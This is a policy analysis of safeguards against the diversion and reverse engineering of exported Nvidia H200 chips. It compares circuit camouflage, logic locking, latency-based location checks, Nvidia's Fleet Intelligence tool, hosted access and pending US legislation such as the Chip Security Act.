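However, the threat worked on something BIS could easily see, since a refused visit is obvious. It is a much weaker deterrent against conduct that leaves no trace. Suppose that losing its supply would cost a buyer $1 billion. If removing one chip carried a 0.6 per cent risk of that, the expected loss would be:

0.006 × $1,000,000,000 = $6 million

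The buyer loses its supply only if BIS does not believe that the chip broke, so it risks far less for one specimen than the severity of that loss suggests.

The threat of losing supply also does little to deter a company that expects no more chips, though the company may still want American software, repairs and other goods. Beijing itself has blocked most H200 imports, and by November Nvidia had stopped shipping licensed H200s.

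Deterrence should work best on companies such as Tencent, which have large businesses that an Entity List designation would hurt, and worst on a small assembler with an empty office, whose owners could register another company the following week. BIS could therefore license only large, established buyers and require them to install the servers themselves. But those buyers might not be free to refuse a request from the Chinese armed forces, even if complying meant losing access to American chips.

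## Tests of technical safeguards

Chipmakers can build some safeguards into the chip, where they work without an inspector's visit. Some make the die harder to copy once someone has opened the chip, and others help show where a working chip is. Researchers have found ways around many published versions of both, so a useful test measures how much time, money and skill it takes to defeat a safeguard.

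### Camouflaged gates

A camouflaged gate looks like one kind of gate under a microscope but works as another. Designers hide the difference in something an ordinary image doesn't show, such as the atoms added to the silicon to change how it conducts, or a contact that looks connected but isn't. An analyst can then trace every wire correctly and still get the wrong netlist.

Knechtel, Patnaik and Sinanoglu (2019), in *Protect Your Chip Design Intellectual Property*, give the cost of one well-known design, a cell that can act as any of three gates. Compared with an ordinary gate, it takes up four times the area, uses 5.5 times the power and switches 1.6 times more slowly. Designers therefore camouflage only some of their gates. If they camouflaged one in 20, the logic would grow by about 15 per cent:

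1 + 0.05 × (4 − 1) = 1.15

The H200's die is already close to the largest that a lithography machine can print in one exposure, so Nvidia would probably have to give up some computing blocks to make room. Most camouflage also requires the foundry to change how it makes transistors.

Fan, Koblah and Forte (2026), in *Disguising Topology and Side-Channel Information through Covert Gate- and ML-Enabled IP Camouflaging*, tried to disguise whole small circuits, taken from ciphers, as different ones. They tested the disguises on software that labels the gates in a netlist. When they disguised part of a cipher called PRESENT as part of the more common AES, the software scored 0.95 out of 1 for identifying the decoy and 0.05 for identifying the real function. Disguising it as part of a third cipher, DES, worked less well, with average scores of 0.37 for the decoy and 0.10 for the real function.

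The disguised circuits were 2 to 14 per cent larger than the decoys they imitated. The overhead relative to the hidden circuit is probably much higher, because the AES decoy handles eight bits at a time and is larger than the PRESENT circuit it hides, which handles only four. The method that produced these results can handle only about 200 logic elements, and the team modelled the circuits without manufacturing them.

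Designers can also target the image-recognition software. In *CAPTIVE*, Afandizadeh Zargari, AshrafiAmiri and colleagues (2021) added small squares of extra material to the layouts of 11 types of gate, and the accuracy of automatic recognition fell from nearly 100 per cent to about 30. They used simulated images of 45-nanometre layouts, not photographs of a real chip. People can still recognise the altered gates, so the changes would add to an analyst's labelling work without hiding much.

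Camouflage conceals what a gate does, not how the factory made it. A laboratory could still cut through an H200 and measure TSMC's transistors.

### Logic locking

Logic locking adds gates to a circuit so that it gives wrong outputs without a secret key, which the designer loads into protected memory after manufacture. One aim is to stop a foundry from making and selling extra chips. A locked H200 would reach its buyer with the key already loaded and run normally, but anyone who copied its netlist would also need the key.

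Aksoy, Munir and Akleylek (2026), in *Hardware-Efficient Compound IC Protection with Lightweight Cryptography*, locked four test circuits with each of four common methods and ran known attacks on all 16 locked circuits. Every lock failed, the weakest in 19 seconds and the strongest in about six hours. They then ran attacks on their own scheme, which combines a lock with a small cipher, and none succeeded within three days on one 32-processor server. That is a clear improvement, but a government laboratory could run attacks for far longer and on many more machines.

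| | Smallest circuit | Largest circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Area before locking | 9,426 µm² | 135,983 µm² |
| Extra area | 106% | 1.6% |
| Extra delay on the longest path | 73% | 62% |
| Power, compared with the unlocked circuit | 11 times | 2 times |

The extra area would be negligible on a die as large as the H200's. The delay looks much more serious, because a processor's longest path limits its clock speed. But the real slowdown and power use would probably be lower than these figures, since the key doesn't change while the chip runs and most of the lock therefore has to settle only once.

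The lock also hides less than one might expect. With a wrong key, the underlying method gives wrong answers for only about two patterns of the 32 inputs it protects, out of

2³² ≈ 4.3 billion

A company would have trouble making an exact copy from the netlist, but an engineer could still use it to learn most of how Nvidia arranges its multipliers.

### Splitting manufacture between factories

A designer can also keep any one factory from seeing the whole chip. An advanced foundry makes the transistors, and a second factory that the designer trusts adds the wiring on top. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, promoted the idea. *A New Paradigm in Split Manufacturing* (2019) reports successful demonstrations on complex chips, and *A Survey on Split Manufacturing* (2020) gives a fault rate of about zero and a performance loss of about 5 per cent.

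This would help a designer who distrusted the foundry. It does nothing against a buyer, who receives the finished chip with every layer in place. Knechtel and colleagues rate the ordinary version as offering no protection against end users.

Neither Nvidia nor AMD appears to have said publicly that its accelerators use camouflage, logic locking or split manufacturing. At least one processor, the MiG-V, uses logic locking, but it is not an AI accelerator (the MiG-V is listed in the references of *The Impact of Logic Locking on Confidentiality*, 2025).

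### Encrypted firmware and tamper detection

A maker can encrypt firmware so that only the chip, using a key stored inside it, can read the code. This barely slows the chip because it decrypts the code when loading it. Nvidia's accelerators already check firmware signatures, which stops people from changing the code but not from reading it. The H200 also has a confidential-computing mode, which hides a customer's data from the data centre's operator and relies on keys stored in the chip. Tee and Happel (2026) point out in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that Nvidia did not design this mode to resist advanced attacks by someone with physical access.

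Even perfect encryption would hide only programs, because the multipliers and their wiring stay visible in the silicon.

The Pentagon requires anti-tamper measures for critical technology in American weapons, including exports, because an enemy may capture a weapon or a buyer may take it apart. It keeps most of the details secret, so outsiders cannot compare these measures with a locked circuit on cost or strength.

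A civilian equivalent is the security module that banks use to protect their cryptographic keys. Some of these modules have a mesh of fine wires around the circuits and erase the keys if anyone cuts it. An accelerator maker could do something similar, although the mesh would have to leave room to cool a 700-watt chip. A guided missile contains secret software worth erasing, but much of what a rival designer would want from an H200 is in the physical layout of its circuits, which erasure would leave intact.

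### How a reply limits a chip's distance

Location verification uses a landmark server, a computer at a known place. The server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with its private key and sends it back. The signature shows which chip replied, and the new number each time means that an old reply won't work. Since no signal can travel faster than light, the time taken sets a maximum distance:

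distance ≤ speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

For a round trip of 10 milliseconds:

300,000 km/s × 0.010 s ÷ 2 = 1,500 km

Light travels through optical fibre at about two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum, which reduces the maximum distance between the chip and a landmark to 1,000 kilometres. Each landmark's limit defines a circle on the map, and the chip has to be where the circles overlap.

A quick reply to a server is strong evidence that a chip is nearby, but a slow one is weak evidence that it is far away, because networks often add delay. Shanghai is about 3,800 kilometres from Singapore, so a signal takes at least 38 milliseconds to make the round trip over fibre. A chip that answers a Singapore server in 5 milliseconds must be within 500 kilometres of it and can't be in China. If the reply takes 60 milliseconds, the chip could be in Shanghai or near the server on a congested connection.

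IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* proposed this approach in 2024. AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites research suggesting that fewer than 500 landmarks could cover the world. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) estimates the cost at under $1 million for the firmware and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmarks. Nvidia's data-centre business earns more than $12.5 million in about 15 minutes, so cost is not a serious objection.

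### Trials on real chips

Researchers have already built a basic version for the H100. The most detailed public trial is by Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, who wanted to help customers check whether a rented chip is where the cloud company says it is. They measured the delay to a B200 from 169 internet probes around the world. One probe gave a physically impossible reading, so they discarded it. The nearest probe had a round trip of 0.79 milliseconds:

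200,000 km/s × 0.00079 s ÷ 2 = 79 km

Together, the probes placed the chip within 44 kilometres of its claimed data centre and ruled out all 11 false locations tested. They placed an older V100 within 270 kilometres, because the nearest reliable probe was farther away. A weaker set-up with only 30 landmarks ruled out cities such as Tokyo and New York but could not distinguish Sofia, the claimed site, from Reykjavik.

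The false locations were only names on a list. Nobody moved a chip to see whether the test would detect the move, and nobody tried to defeat the test. The trial therefore shows that the measurements work on an honest operator's machine, which is a much easier task than catching a smuggler.

The method also depends on knowing which chip replied. Tee and Happel suggest identifying chips by tiny manufacturing differences instead of relying only on a stored key. They ran a short program on 24 rented H200s and matched each result to records of earlier runs. A single run identified the right chip 98.8 per cent of the time, and the better of two runs identified it every time. Twenty-four chips is a small sample next to the 880,000 that BIS has approved, and they have not tested whether the differences survive transport or large changes in temperature.

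The test is currently much better at identifying a chip than at locating it, partly because its program takes about 2.9 seconds to run, and the server has to subtract that time before it can calculate a distance. An error of 10 milliseconds, about 0.3 per cent of the running time, would change the distance limit by 1,000 kilometres.

### What location checks would miss in China

These checks suit chips that should be in Malaysia and may have gone to China. They are much less useful for H200s licensed to Chinese buyers, because a chip that moves from an approved data centre in Beijing to a weapons institute in the same city has not left the country. If the two sites are 10 kilometres apart, the move changes the round trip over fibre by at most a tenth of a millisecond, which ordinary network delays would hide. Even the 44-kilometre result is too coarse to tell the two sites apart. Good measurements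 would also be hard to get without landmarks in or near China, and the Chinese government would have to allow any on its territory.

A chip can respond to remote checks only when it is switched on and connected, so they cannot track it during shipping, in a warehouse or on a laboratory bench. The operator can explain a missing response by saying that the chip failed. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 A100s and H100s at an American supercomputing centre, which replaced about 0.45 per cent of them a year. At that rate, a site with 10,000 chips would replace about 45 a year.

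They also propose a check that needs no network. BIS would pick serial numbers at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office. BIS could lend the owner replacement chips in the meantime. A false inventory would be less likely to pass this check, but like an inspector's sample, it would probably not detect a single missing chip. BIS would also need a register of who owns each chip, and staff who can tell a real module from a replica.

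### Nvidia's tracking tool

Nvidia introduced its own system, Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025. Customers install a program that reports on their chips' condition and estimates their location from delays in communicating with Nvidia's servers. Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, judged that it would do little against smuggling because operators could decline to use it. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* reported that the software would come first to Blackwell chips and that Nvidia was exploring support for older chips, including Hopper models such as the H200.

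Nvidia has since made the tool less voluntary. In November 2026 Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* described a Bloomberg report that cloud companies in Southeast Asia must enrol to become official Nvidia partners. On 30 November Nvidia said it would require the tool at all neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the system covers more than 100,000 chips and will let Nvidia confirm their identity and location during BIS inspections. Nvidia has not said what happens to a company that refuses.

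It is unclear how much the requirement affects the approved buyers. Companies such as Tencent and Didi are not neoclouds in the usual sense, and Nvidia has stopped shipping licensed H200s to China. The requirement is much more relevant to the Southeast Asian smuggling routes. But a company that plans to divert chips might never connect them to the system, so Nvidia would have to compare the chips that are connected with those it sold.

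### Bills in Congress

The Chip Security Act would legally require such checks. Its sponsors introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 in March 2026. The committee's version gave the Commerce Department up to a year after the bill becomes law to require that exported AI chips have a "chip security mechanism", a way to check whether anyone has diverted them.

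The committee's text of the Chip Security Act is looser than the tracking mandate that supporters and critics often describe. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, notes that periodic visits or inventories would count as a mechanism, and that the department would choose which kind to require. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) adds that the bill does not force makers to install location tracking or a remote off-switch and allows some waivers. Rehman, who has no legal training, also sensibly objects to the word "periodic" because a buyer that knows when the auditors are coming can prepare. The department could still require surprise checks under the same text, but it would need Beijing's consent to carry them out in China.

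The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". In November Representative Bill Foster, a Democratic co-sponsor, said Nvidia's staff had told him privately that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster had nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. But Nvidia now requires some customers to use its own tracking tool, so it is hard to argue that tracking is infeasible, though it may not work against a dishonest operator.

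By 4 December the leaders of both chambers and the relevant committee chairmen had agreed to put the bill into the annual defence bill, Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for decades, so the measure will probably become law, but nobody had published the final text. The same package includes two other chip measures:

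- The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and limit remote access to advanced chips abroad.
- The Match Act would restrict chipmaking equipment and require companies such as ASML to get permission before servicing restricted machines in China.

The first of these would not by itself end licensed sales of the older H200.

A separate bill would pay informants. *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* describes the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which the Senate passed in May 2026. People whose original information leads to a penalty would receive 10 to 30 per cent of the fine collected. An employee might know, for example, that a customer is a front for a weapons institute, which no signal from a chip could reveal. However, an informant inside China would take a very large risk.

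### Objections to tracking

Chinese officials suspect that chips with tracking functions could give the United States a hidden way into their systems. China's top cybersecurity regulator questioned Nvidia about this, and Nvidia denied that its chips have a "backdoor". According to Jacobs, Fleet Intelligence cannot switch a chip off or change how it behaves, and anyone can read its source code. This largely answers the concern about the tool, but it answers the concern about the chip less fully because much of the underlying firmware is not public. A Chinese laboratory that wanted to check Nvidia's denial would have to study the firmware and the silicon, so tracking could give it a respectable reason to reverse engineer the chip.

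Tracking could also make chips less secure if the new code has flaws. The Center for AI Safety, an American group that supports location checks, replies that the checks would extend functions the chips already have and add no hardware vulnerabilities. But a software update can introduce software vulnerabilities, and a landmark network gives intruders another target. Makers can reduce this risk by keeping the new code small and letting outsiders examine it.

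The privacy objection depends on how much data the system collects. Knowing the country reveals little about a data centre that already advertises its address. Fleet Intelligence collects more, including how busy the chips are and how much power they draw, which a customer might not want its supplier to know. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) suggests that a chip could measure its own distance from landmarks and report only that it is in a permitted area. This would protect privacy well, but the chip's identity key would need stronger physical protection than current chips provide.

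Chipmakers also fear losing sales. A Chinese company that expects a tracked H200 to cause trouble with its regulator may buy a Huawei chip instead, and if Beijing banned tracked chips, a tracking requirement would amount to a ban on exports to China. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, has argued that BIS could give chipmakers a reason to cooperate by applying looser limits to chips that can prove their location, especially in countries with a smuggling problem. That could work well in Malaysia, but looser American limits might not be enough in China, where Beijing objects to the tracking itself.

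### Hosted access

Under hosted access, a trusted operator keeps the chips in its own building and customers use them over a network. Customers never touch the chips, so they can't strip a die, measure its transistors or send a chip to someone else. This protects against dissection much better than camouflage does, and it doesn't require a new chip. Customers can still run timing tests, but these reveal far less.

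The operator also has more control than a distant exporter. It can see how many chips a customer uses and for how long, send failed modules back to the maker, and close an account the same day. If its building is in the United States or a cooperative country, American officials can inspect it without Beijing's permission.

Identifying the real customer is much harder. A missile institute could rent computing power through a small AI company with a plausible website. Avellar and Grunewald recommend checking who owns each customer, comparing the customer's stated use with its normal business, and having auditors review how much computing power the operator gives each customer. They rate these checks as low or medium in effectiveness. Comparing stated use with normal business would catch a furniture shop that wanted 500 accelerators, but not an engineering company that simulated airflow for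 both a civilian client and a missile maker.

Hosted access also depends on the operator being honest. Megaspeed was an Nvidia cloud partner before American officials accused it of posing a diversion risk. An operator that makes most of its money from Chinese customers has a reason not to question them closely, and even an honest operator may have promised not to look at its customers' programs.

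BIS's January 2026 policy for China allows approved buyers to own the chips, although BIS could have relied on hosted access instead. Chinese companies have good reasons to prefer ownership, since a foreign operator could cut them off and would hold their data. The November rule still lets them rent a limited amount of computing abroad without a licence.

### Matching safeguards to losses

| Safeguard | Military use of computing power | Chips passed on | Design and manufacturing know-how |
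|---|---|---|---|
| Camouflage and logic locking | No effect | No effect | Slow down recovery of the circuit; do not hide the process |
| Split manufacture | No effect | No effect | Hides the design from a foundry, not from a buyer |
| Encrypted firmware | No effect | No effect | Hides programs, not circuits |
| Tamper detection | No effect | No effect on an unopened module | Can erase keys, not circuits |
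| Location checks | No effect on remote users | Can reveal a move abroad once the chip is running | Almost no effect |
| Random return requests | No effect | Likely to reveal large losses | Unlikely to reveal one missing chip |
| Hosted access | Helps only if the operator identifies the user | Prevents it if the operator is honest | Prevents dissection, but not timing tests |

Nvidia cannot add camouflage or locks to H200s that it has already made, and it has little reason to redesign a chip two generations behind its best. These protections could therefore appear only in new designs, which BIS might not license for China for years. A software update could add location checks to older chips, but the owner would have to install it. BIS could make installation a condition of future licences. For chips already in China, installation would depend on the buyer's cooperation and probably on Beijing's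 permission.
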